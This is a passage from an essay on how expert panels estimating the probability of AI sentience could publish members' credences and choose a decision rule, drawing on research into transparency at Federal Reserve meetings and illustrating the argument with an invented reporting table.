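A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because after 1993 the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections, and the economy was in a different state. So Hansen and colleagues also compared less experienced members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make, so they should respond more strongly if reputation is the cause. The paper quotes Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who said that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed tends to be "more moderate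 in his opposition to Governors".

After the change, the newcomers used more numbers and covered more topics in the economic discussion than their experienced colleagues, which fits better preparation. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics, kept closer to what the others were discussing and used less dissenting language. Both discipline and conformity therefore seem to have played a part. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, talked about later. Newcomers became more influential, which suggests that they were bringing more useful information. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

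That conclusion is less certain than the finding that the meetings changed. Influence over topics is an indirect measure of information, and colleagues might take up a newcomer's topic because it is safe. The study also doesn't show whether interest-rate decisions improved. Meade and Stasavage had earlier studied the same change and found that members became less inclined to dissent from the chair, and Fehrler and Hughes found conformity in a laboratory experiment on transparency.

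A sentience panel should expect some of both effects. Members who know that their private credences will be published have a reason to read the dossier properly before the first deadline, rather than leaving it until the meeting, but also a reason to avoid giving a figure that looks foolish. Theoretical work that Hansen and colleagues review suggests that people who are unsure of their own expertise tend to conform, while those who are confident may exaggerate to look clever. A panel on AI sentience could easily include both kinds of people.

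The Fed's transcripts name every speaker. A table of credences under code names should have weaker effects, although nobody appears to have tested this on a sentience panel. Delaying publication offers little protection by itself, since the Fed's members changed how they spoke even though the transcripts would stay private for five years. Organisers would do better to publish the figures anonymously and promptly and keep no verbatim record of the discussion. Members use meetings to ask naive questions and try out half-formed arguments, and the Fed's members asked fewer questions once they knew outsiders would eventually read the transcripts.

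If only one member of a nine-person panel has ever argued in public that chatbots might suffer, everyone will guess who wrote 60%. Organisers should explain exactly what they will publish before members fill in the first form, and let members see the paraphrase of their reasons before it is published. If a reason would identify its author, organisers could offer to separate it from the figures. Readers would then lose one explanation, but this is a smaller loss than if the member gave a false credence to avoid being identified.

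Members would probably state their private credences more candidly if the organisers kept them secret. But then nobody outside the panel could use those credences, and members would still have a reason to shade the published final figures. The objection is a better reason to publish the private credences anonymously than to keep them secret.

### Which figure should decide

The threshold for taking a precaution depends on how its cost compares with the harm it would prevent. If a precaution costs C and prevents a harm of size H if the system is sentient, it is worth taking when the probability of sentience exceeds C/H. A threshold of 15% implies that the harm is about 6.7 times as large as the cost of preventing it. Experts on sentience have no special authority over that ratio, so whoever commissions the panel should set it and explain it publicly. The commissioner must also choose which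 credence to compare with the threshold.

| Rule | Result for the nine members | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The private mean decides | Precautions | Discussion can't wear down dissent | Ignores everything members learned from each other |
| The final mean decides | No precautions | Includes new evidence and corrected mistakes | Convergence can flip the verdict |
| Precautions if either mean reaches 15% | Precautions | Protects the system in doubtful cases | Acts as a lower threshold that nobody chose openly |

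The first rule is hard to defend. If the interpretability researcher presented a finding that raised everyone's credence from about 10% to about 50%, the developer could ignore the finding because the private mean would still be below the threshold. Members would also have little reason to take the discussion seriously.

Under the third rule, a chance variation in either round can trigger precautions. Suppose a panel's mean ought to be 13%, but small accidents, such as which paper a member happened to reread, make the reported mean vary around that with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single reported mean would reach the 15% threshold about 25% of the time. If the means from the two rounds varied independently, at least one would reach it about 44% of the time. The same people produce both means, so the real increase would be smaller, but it would always lead to more precautions. A commissioner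 who wants to be more cautious can openly set the threshold at 12%.

The final mean is the best default, because only the final credences can reflect all the evidence that members brought. But when the private mean reaches the threshold and the final one doesn't, the discussion has changed the outcome, and somebody ought to check how. A sensible compromise is to base lasting precautions on the final mean, and to impose inexpensive, reversible ones for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, when the two means fall on opposite sides of the threshold. During that time a second panel or a few outsiders can examine why members changed their credences. The commissioner should list the temporary measures in advance, because pausing the distressing tests for three months would cost the developer little, but withdrawing a product for that long could cost a great deal.

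The commissioner must fix the whole rule before anyone opens a form. The panel has produced six pooled figures, since each round gives a mean, a median and a geometric mean of odds. Only the private mean reaches 15%. Someone who prefers no precautions could choose any of the other five and defend the choice respectably, for example by saying that the median resists outliers or that averaging odds suits very small probabilities. Someone who wants precautions could make the equally respectable argument that only the private figures are independent. Both might believe their own arguments, so a promise to choose fairly afterwards isn't enough.

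The written rule should specify the round, the type of average, the threshold, and whether exactly 15% counts. It should also cover rounding and members who drop out. The custodian can keep the rule with the sealed forms and publish it with the report.

It is better if panel members don't know the threshold. In the final round, a member whose credence was 40% and who wanted precautions could have reported 57% and raised the mean to exactly 15%. Using the median would prevent this, since a member already above the median can't move it by reporting a higher figure. However, the median would also stay at 10% if the four highest members all became certain that the system was sentient, so it is a poor guide to a serious risk that only a minority can see. Using the mean and not telling members the threshold is a reasonable compromise, though they may guess it if the commissioner has used the same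 figure before.

### A model reporting table

A report should list the members' names and fields, the exact question, the dossier and the decision rule, and show theory weights separately. The main table gives each member's two credences under a code name that readers can't match to a name on the list. The reasons below are invented, but about as long as a real table could fit.

| Member | Private | After discussion | Main reason for changing or staying | What the member still disputes |
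|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | The internal state shapes choices in unrelated tasks | Whether any computer could feel |
| B | 3% | 5% | Same finding as A | Whether any computer could feel |
| C | 5% | 6% | Less sure that feeling needs a living body | How much weight biological theories deserve |
| D | 8% | 8% | Already knew every finding on the list | Whether the internal state causes the trade-offs in the pain test |
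| E | 10% | 10% | Almost moved because of the internal state, but found the evidence too indirect | Same question as D |
| F | 15% | 10% | The training data describe the pain test | How far imitation explains the trade-offs |
| G | 30% | 15% | Same finding as F | How far imitation explains the trade-offs |
| H | 40% | 20% | Found the sceptics better informed, but names no finding | Nothing stated |
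| I | 60% | 40% | The system's workspace is less complete than the dossier suggested | Whether the right computation is enough for feeling |
| Mean | 19.2% | 13.1% | | |
| Median | 10% | 10% | | |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 10.6% | | |

The last column separates disputes that more work could settle from those it probably couldn't. An experiment could help panelists D and E, whereas panelists A, B and I disagree about computers in general.

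A regulator should ask about H's row first. H went from 40% to 20% without naming any evidence, and if H had stayed at 40%, the final mean would have been above the threshold. The custodian can ask H about the change without revealing who H is, and the temporary precautions would leave time for an answer.
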